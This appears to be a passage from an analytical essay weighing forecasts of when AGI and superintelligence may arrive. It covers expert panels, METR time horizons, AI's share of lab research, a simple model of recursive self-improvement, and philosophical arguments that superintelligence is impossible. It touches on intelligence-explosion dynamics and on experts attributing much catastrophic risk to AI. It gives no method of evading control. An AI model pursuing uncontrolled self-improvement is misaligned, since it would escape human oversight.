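| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 40 percent by 2050, 80 percent by 2100 |
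| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 40 percent by 2047, 80 percent by 2100 |

Metaculus's date is much earlier than LEAP's partly because its tests are easier. A machine could pass all four without being able to run a law firm's caseload or manage a clinical trial. The site's users are also self-selected. In October 2022, according to Hadshar, the site's dates were 2028 for the weak version and 2040 for the strong one. After more than three years of rapid progress, the strong date had moved about seven years earlier and the weak date was unchanged.

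In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40 percent chance. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with forecasts ranging from hours to years ahead. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

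Prediction markets are badly suited to dates decades away. At 4 percent interest, a dollar payable at the end of 2050 is worth about 39 cents today, so even a trader certain of collecting it would pay no more than that. Someone who read the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the trader had serious doubts. A contract would have to pay interest to avoid this.

### What the panels got wrong

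Some of LEAP's forecasts can already be checked. One concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the survey's questions between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent, and another quarter put it above 81 percent.

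Fourteen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*) and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

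Experts who said 60 percent were right that the event was more likely than not, but they misjudged its timing. A 60 percent chance spread over the years to 2040 at a constant annual rate implies only about a 7 percent chance in the first fourteen months. Most experts would presumably have given an even lower figure for that period, because they expected AI to become better at mathematics over time. Researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey in December 2024 did worse, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

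Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence. Success in one field doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but mathematics is far more general than chess, and the methods that produced this proof are not specific to prime numbers.

Todd (2026) scores several more forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

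| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75 percent by 2030 (median expert) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 14 percent in 2026 (median expert) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
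| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of U.S. work that AI assists | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

The panelists' forecast of task length was out of date almost as soon as they made it. The best figure was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened, and METR published the result for Mythos Preview three days before the wave closed. In October, Todd thought task length was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year.

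Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd has argued publicly since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he may be more likely to notice forecasts that were too slow. Other evidence is more mixed. Among the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI scored, the median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also fairly close on two other tests and nearly exact on a third. Their only large miss was on a test of hacking skill, where they guessed 20 points too low.

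Forecasters have mainly misjudged how well AI performs on tests, and much less how quickly it changes the world. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd says most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

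LEAP's definition of AGI falls between the two. It doesn't require companies to adopt the system, but it does require skill at nearly every kind of office work, including work that no benchmark measures. The misses are good reason to think the panel's 40 percent by 2050 is too low. Raising it to 60 percent would be reasonable, but raising it to 95 percent would require assuming that tests in mathematics and programming measure skill in every profession.

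### From months to decades

Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions that were mostly resolved within about a year. A government in power this month will usually still be in power next month, so people who expect little change tend to score well. The same habit has made their forecasts much less accurate in AI, where an important measure of the best systems has often doubled in less than a year. A good forecasting record in one subject may partly reflect a temperament that suits that subject.

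There is little evidence on whether accuracy over one year predicts accuracy over thirty, and Epoch AI's results for 2025 don't help to choose between early and late dates. LEAP's researchers may find a connection, but they would have to wait until the 2040s to learn whether the people with the best early record were right about the long run.

Superforecasters moved toward earlier and larger effects from AI between 2022 and 2026, and again within the nine months between LEAP's first and eighth waves. A rational forecaster should never be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because someone who is sure that next year's evidence will raise a forecast from 40 percent to 50 already has a reason to say 50 today. If the superforecasters' trend continues, they have been updating too slowly, and anyone who expects it to continue should forecast an earlier date than they do.

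### Forecasts of restraint

Whether governments will hold AI back is a political question, so superforecasters may well estimate e (the chance that work continues unhindered) better than f (the chance that it then succeeds). In Wave 8, the institute asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published summary omits their answers.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the following wave, in May and June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the U.S. government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count toward the forecast, because Anthropic had already released them.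 Even blocking a release would be a mild restraint, since the company could still use the model to develop the next one.

Disasters also lower e. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Experts attributed most of that risk to AI, so in many of these cases AI would already be extremely capable when the disaster came.

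In December 2026, forecasters at the Swift Centre estimated a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). Oscar calculates that their forecasts move the median date for such AI back by seven to nine months, assuming that pacing is equally likely whether the technology is close or far away. That assumption is doubtful, because governments would have more time to act if it were far away.

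If we count any delay of a year or more as hindrance, e is about 0.8. But a one-year delay hardly affects whether superintelligence exists by 2050, so for that date h would be nearly as high as f. To learn whether people could prevent superintelligence, we would need forecasts that assume much stronger restraint, such as a twenty-year cap on computing power that the United States and China both enforced.

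AI may soon make such forecasts much cheaper to get. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems have matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the main pool of superforecasters, had complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the superforecasters' views on when this would happen lacked nuance. But ForecastBench covers ordinary questions whose answers arrive fairly soon. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. How a cap on computing power would affect AI is also a conditional question, and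 nobody will be able to score the forecasts if governments never impose the cap.

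## Trends, growth models and bottlenecks

Many forecasters of advanced AI start by plotting what AI systems can do against time and extending the line. The trends of 2026 are good evidence that AI will keep improving fast for the next year or two. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the steepest trends come from tasks that a computer can grade, and nobody knows how long AI can keep speeding up its own development.

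### Time horizons

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and times them. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to how long the task takes people. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how hard a task the AI can do, not how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

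Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by late November 2026 the time horizon of the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached about a working week and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls guessing in January that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

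The individual values are rough. In January, METR's set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to find the model's limit.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would shift forecasts less than a slowdown in growth would. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000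 hours, about a working year, in the summer of 2028. If the 40-hour estimate is too long by a factor of 2.3, that date slips by only about four months. If the estimate is right but the doubling time returns to seven months, the date moves to early 2030.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the rapid growth between early 2024 and early 2025, when the time horizon of Claude models rose from about four minutes to an hour, but it can't explain the growth since.

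A more serious limit is that METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs are not like that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended work for its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

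This weakness plausibly comes from how models are trained. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and a computer rewards correct answers. That is hard to do when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as with choosing a research direction. AI would have to make such choices well to take over AI research.

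### How much research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published measures of how much of their research AI now does, but the measures are different. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models rated how far Claude had led it. The estimate measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research became. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74).

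OpenAI's November 2026 post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so they may be giving the agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also keep back tasks they expect the agents to fail.

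These results are well below METR's. The best systems succeed about half the time on METR tasks that represent a week's work, while OpenAI's agents reach that rate on tasks that represent two to four hours' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80 percent success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

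The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high, because METR's best measured value at 80 percent was 3.1 hours in May. But even 3.1 hours is about fifteen times 12 minutes. If that gap stayed constant, real research would lag the benchmark by about 14 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a much better reason to expect slow progress. He also discusses the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible for anyone. A few of these would make an 80 percent success rate very hard to reach, however good the AI was.

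The broadest measure is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range: 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's self-assessment, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

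### When self-improvement speeds up

A twofold speed-up is much smaller than the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described. His argument left out how much harder each improvement might be than the last. If the difficulty rises too fast, machines that design better machines will keep improving, but more and more slowly.

A simple model gives the dividing line. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the supply of computers is fixed. Let S be the software's capability, measured by how fast it does research, and let R be the total research done so far. Let r be the number of times S doubles whenever R doubles. In suitable units,

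S = R^r, so R = S^(1/r)

For S to double, R must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software now does research twice as fast. Each doubling of S therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r = 2, that is 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so progress speeds up. If r = 0.5, it is 2^1, or 2, so progress slows down. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes six months.

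| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | About 510 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | About 20 months |

When r is above 1, the equation allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. At some point, software gets close to the best that its computers can run, r falls below 1, and progress slows. We can't determine from the model whether that happens before or after superintelligence.

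Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 the Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. Most of their central estimates were above 1, but the one for Stockfish, a chess program, was about 0.8. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put r for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If we spread the probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 58 percent. The evidence is too thin to be confident either way, because nobody has good records of how much research went into each improvement.

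### Whether experiments hold research back

In the model, software that is twice as capable is assumed to do research twice as fast. This may be wrong, because AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, and experiments need compute. If doubling capability speeds up research by a factor of only 2^a, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1/a. With a = 0.5, for example, r must be above 2. If we spread the probability across Davidson and Houlden's range as before, the chance of that is about 27 percent.

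In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers' labor, using data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first analysis the two were good substitutes, so adding many AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Their second analysis assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. It found that compute and labor were complements, so extra researchers would soon lack the compute to run experiments.

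The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can learn how to build large models from small experiments. Companies test many ideas on small models first, though some ideas work only at one scale. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle the question, especially because none of them ever had a thousand times more researchers than its chips could support.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes a more general version of the argument. In its simulation, agents search for discoveries by testing hypotheses, and intelligence helps them choose what to test but can't shorten the tests. An agent that picks the best available hypothesis 90 percent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. An agent that always chose perfectly needed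 9.4 units of time to find everything when each test took one unit, and 902 units when each test took 100.

The simulation is a good argument against the idea that a machine could invent a new drug or a new kind of factory in an afternoon. It is a weaker argument against rapid progress in AI research, and Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker for purely digital work. A clever researcher can also design a cheaper test or stop a failing one early, which Luuk's agents can't do. But training a very large model still takes weeks or months, and a company has to wait that long to learn from the result.

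So far nobody has seen this bottleneck slow progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. This only partly supports people who expect an explosion, because a shortage of compute matters more as labor becomes more plentiful. A company could double its pace without trouble and still get stuck at five times its original pace.

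### Chips, electricity, data and money

Those models hold the supply of computers fixed, but it has grown enormously, and much of AI's progress has come from that growth. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip production.

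Neither electricity nor chip production is close to a fixed ceiling. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 but just under 3 percent of the world's electricity. Getting several gigawatts to one place quickly is difficult because power lines and turbines take years to build. Developers can partly avoid this problem by building their own power plants or splitting a training run between sites. Chip factories also take years to build, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the memory they need. These limits are more likely to delay a project by a year or two than to end it.

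Data could be a harder limit. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by training models on problems with checkable answers, which creates training data without new human text. This explains how AI could advance so quickly in mathematics and programming in 2026. It also suggests that the shortage will last longest in work that needs judgment, where answers are harder to check.

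Money is the firmest limit on this kind of growth. If the largest training run costs $10 billion and the cost triples every year, it will reach $810 billion after four years and exceed the world's annual output within nine. So the growth in spending has to slow, probably by the early 2030s. Anthropic's $750 billion of computing commitments show that investors will fund a few more years of growth provided revenue keeps rising, but those commitments could ruin the company if revenue stalls.

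A slowdown in spending would not stop progress, because software also improves. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14). But some of those improvements probably depended on ever-larger experiments, which raises again the question Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle. If AI takes over research before the money runs short, what happens next depends on r. Otherwise, superintelligence could arrive decades later than the trends suggest.

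### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the growth of machine intelligence is unlikely to keep accelerating for long. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

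This figure is compatible with an explosion. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. If total research grew at about the same rate as the number of researchers, r for chips was roughly 5, far above the dividing line. Better chips did not by themselves produce more chip researchers, so chip progress didn't explode. Harder ideas slow the process down only if the difficulty rises faster than the supply of research, and AI might increase that supply enormously.

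Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Every 400 rating points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, though, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether its growth is accelerating can also depend on how we measure it.

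His argument is more persuasive about how long an explosion could last. Someone who predicts a machine thousands of times more intelligent than any person must assume that r stays above 1 for many doublings, including with methods nobody has invented yet. Evidence from the last few years can't support that assumption. But superintelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't require so large a lead, and today's systems may be only a few doublings behind the best human researchers.

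### Capability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from people adopting those products, and argue that AI's economic effects will take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. Large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work.

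Most of this argument concerns adoption, so it gives little reason to doubt that someone will build superintelligence. A company could have such a system long before hospitals adopted it. Adoption has also been fastest in software, where it matters most for self-improvement. Anthropic's engineers reorganized their work around Claude in far less than forty years because they are programmers and built it themselves.

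Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about capability. They doubt that machines could ever far surpass people at tasks such as forecasting. They also point out that AI often has to learn from use in the real world, which is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars, for example, needed many years of cautious testing on public roads. A system that learned only from problems with checkable answers might be brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at running a hospital, which is consistent with METR's results on judgment. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that those results didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

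Slow adoption could also delay gains in capability. If customers take decades to find uses for AI, they will not pay for much larger data centers, and the growth in compute will end sooner.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group later pushed its forecast dates back, then moved them earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

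The group's main model simulates how AI takes over programming and research, and how much each gain speeds up the next. It runs many times with different assumptions, including how fast AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then kept only the simulations that reached that speed-up by November 2026, and compared the result with several simpler methods.

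| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in AI's effect on research speed per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

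The methods agree, but they are not independent. Most of them rely on what Anthropic or its staff reported, or on METR's judgment of evidence that the public can't see. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, then AI's contribution is only about 1.2 times, and there was much less reason to change the forecast. Adding the condition that the speed-up was 1.2 times in May also gives a date later than February.

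The model's record is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping the few simulations that matched is a reasonable fix if the model was basically right but its settings were too cautious. If the model left something out, though, those simulations may have matched for the wrong reasons.

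Naam argues that the group relies on measures that results from real work don't support. At 80 percent success, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times what OpenAI and Google found in practice. This is a strong objection to the scenario's task lengths but a weaker one to the new dates, which rely mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic could answer Naam by publishing the kind of data that OpenAI has published. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a real possibility, but it is premature to forecast one with confidence until Anthropic publishes that data.

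### What a trend can show

A trend has many causes and continues only as long as they do. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane reached an airspeed of about 50 kilometers per hour, and in 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record of about 3,530. Top speed had doubled roughly every twelve years. The 1976 record still stands. Had the trend continued, a pilot today could fly at over 60,000 kilometers per hour, fast enough to escape Earth's gravity. Greater speed was physically possible, as rockets had already shown, but the heat and the cost rose, and governments stopped paying for faster planes.

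The time-horizon trend likewise depends on companies buying more chips every year, investors lending them the money and governments letting them build. METR has only measured the trend under those conditions, so its chart can't show what would happen if governments capped compute. In the earlier formula, the trend provides evidence about f, the chance of success if work continues, but almost none about e, the chance that it continues. Lifland and colleagues, who published their dates partly to persuade people to slow down, make the same distinction when they state that the dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

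## Arguments that superintelligence cannot be built

If superintelligence is impossible, f (the chance of success if work continues) is zero for every date, no matter how steep today's trends are. A few philosophers and scientists have argued that it is impossible, or something close to that. None has proved it, but some of their arguments are good reasons to doubt particular methods or dates.

### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

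The most sweeping argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that nobody will ever engineer a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. In simplified form, their argument runs:

1. AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
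3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

A living body is a complex system, in their sense, because it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings and its parts keep changing how they affect one another. A clock with a thousand parts is only complicated, since a few equations predict what it will do.

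Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case for the fourth premise in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average of one example over a long enough time is the same as the average of many examples at one time. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. A player with $100 will have $105 on average after one round, but a player who wins once and loses once will have $90. Over many rounds, nearly everyone loses almost all their money, but a few very lucky players win so much that the average still grows by 5 percent a round.

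Machine learning depends on a similar regularity. Good results on training data guarantee good results on later data only if both come from the same distribution, and Landgrebe and Smith think human life never meets that condition. They are right that there is no guarantee, but people have no such guarantee either and still cope.

The obvious objection is that brains are physical, and computers can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they can't answer that the mind is something extra. They give three other answers:

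- The principle that computers can simulate every physical system is a conjecture, and nobody has proved it.
- Even if it is true, a simulation needs the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure.
- An exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment.

The second answer is good. It means the objection shows only that AGI is possible in principle, which doesn't help an engineer. The third is much weaker, because a human physicist is also just one path of a non-ergodic system, and a simulated physicist who did equally good physics would be as intelligent as the original.

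The second premise is the most doubtful, because superintelligence may not require modeling a brain. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that AI needs to produce intelligent behavior, not copy the brain, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." A partial model may also be enough, just as weather forecasts are useful even though nobody can predict the atmosphere exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that there are partial models of complex systems, such as language models, but deny that any could cover everything a mind does.

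Rapaport also distinguishes between the lack of a known method and the impossibility of any method. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility without a comparable proof. They argue that modeling complex systems would take a bigger advance than calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance could never happen. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will develop a new mathematics of complex systems, but building intelligence may not require one, since evolution produced brains without any mathematics.

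The AI results of 2026 count directly against one of their predictions. In October, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines would not cope with sequences of text "that are absent from their training material". The Riemann hypothesis proof that Claude helped to find, announced the next month, could not have been in anyone's training data. They also argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do, partly because models have seen the answers. This is often a fair complaint, but it can't apply to a proof that nobody had written. (They concede that faulty benchmarks would not show AGI to be impossible anyway.)

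The proof is not evidence against the fourth premise, because mathematics has fixed rules and results that a computer can check, while a conversation or a political crisis has neither. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, also doesn't let anyone predict turbulence in detail. Someone who accepted the fourth premise could still expect machines to surpass humans at mathematics, but not in social skills.

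### The theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation. But they argue that machine learning can't produce human-like AI, because the learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, below some maximum size, that satisfies

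P(A(s) is in B(s)) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B(s) contains those a person might show in s. The margin ε(n) can be small, but must not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. If there are 1,000 possible behaviors and people might show 10 of them, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia needs to find such a program only with some reasonable probability.

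The proof uses a puzzle already known to be intractable, given a standard but unproved assumption. We receive samples of data and are told that either a short, fast program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. We have to say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, we would choose the first case, and otherwise the second. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible under the assumption, so no such method exists.

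*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The data in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a good cipher. The proof therefore works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must learn every such pattern, but the method only needs to learn human behavior. If we replace "human behavior" with "the correct labels for a set of photographs", the same mathematics would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which they have been able to do since 2012.

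The theorem is a worst-case result. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also intractable in general, but it is trivial if all the cities lie along one straight road. Human behavior is highly structured, and a learning method can be designed to favor the right kind of structure, as some neural networks are for images. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is an easy case.

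A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds an argument from evolution. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either the standard assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the general idea that minds are too hard to produce, but it doesn't show that a company can produce one in a decade, since evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from samples of human behavior.

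The definition of the task also makes the theorem a poor guide to superintelligence. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a person might do, so a machine would fail if it answered every question better than any human could.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that AI built in the next few decades would not capture even one coherent part of the human mind, such as reasoning or problem-solving. AI's mathematical results this year don't affect their theorem, but they make that conclusion much harder to apply to superintelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that Claude doesn't reason as people do. That may be true, but a superintelligence wouldn't have to. Models also learn mathematics partly from programs that check their answers, and Dr. Ingenia's samples of human behavior include no such feedback.

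They are right, however, that being possible in principle is far from enough to show that superintelligence is inevitable. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

### Whether "far beyond human" means anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but we don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than humans.

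This is a good objection to a single scale of intelligence but, like Müller's, it is weaker against Bostrom's field-by-field definition. A machine far ahead of the best humans in every field is more capable than they are, however we weight the fields. The weights matter only if a machine is ahead in some fields and behind in others.

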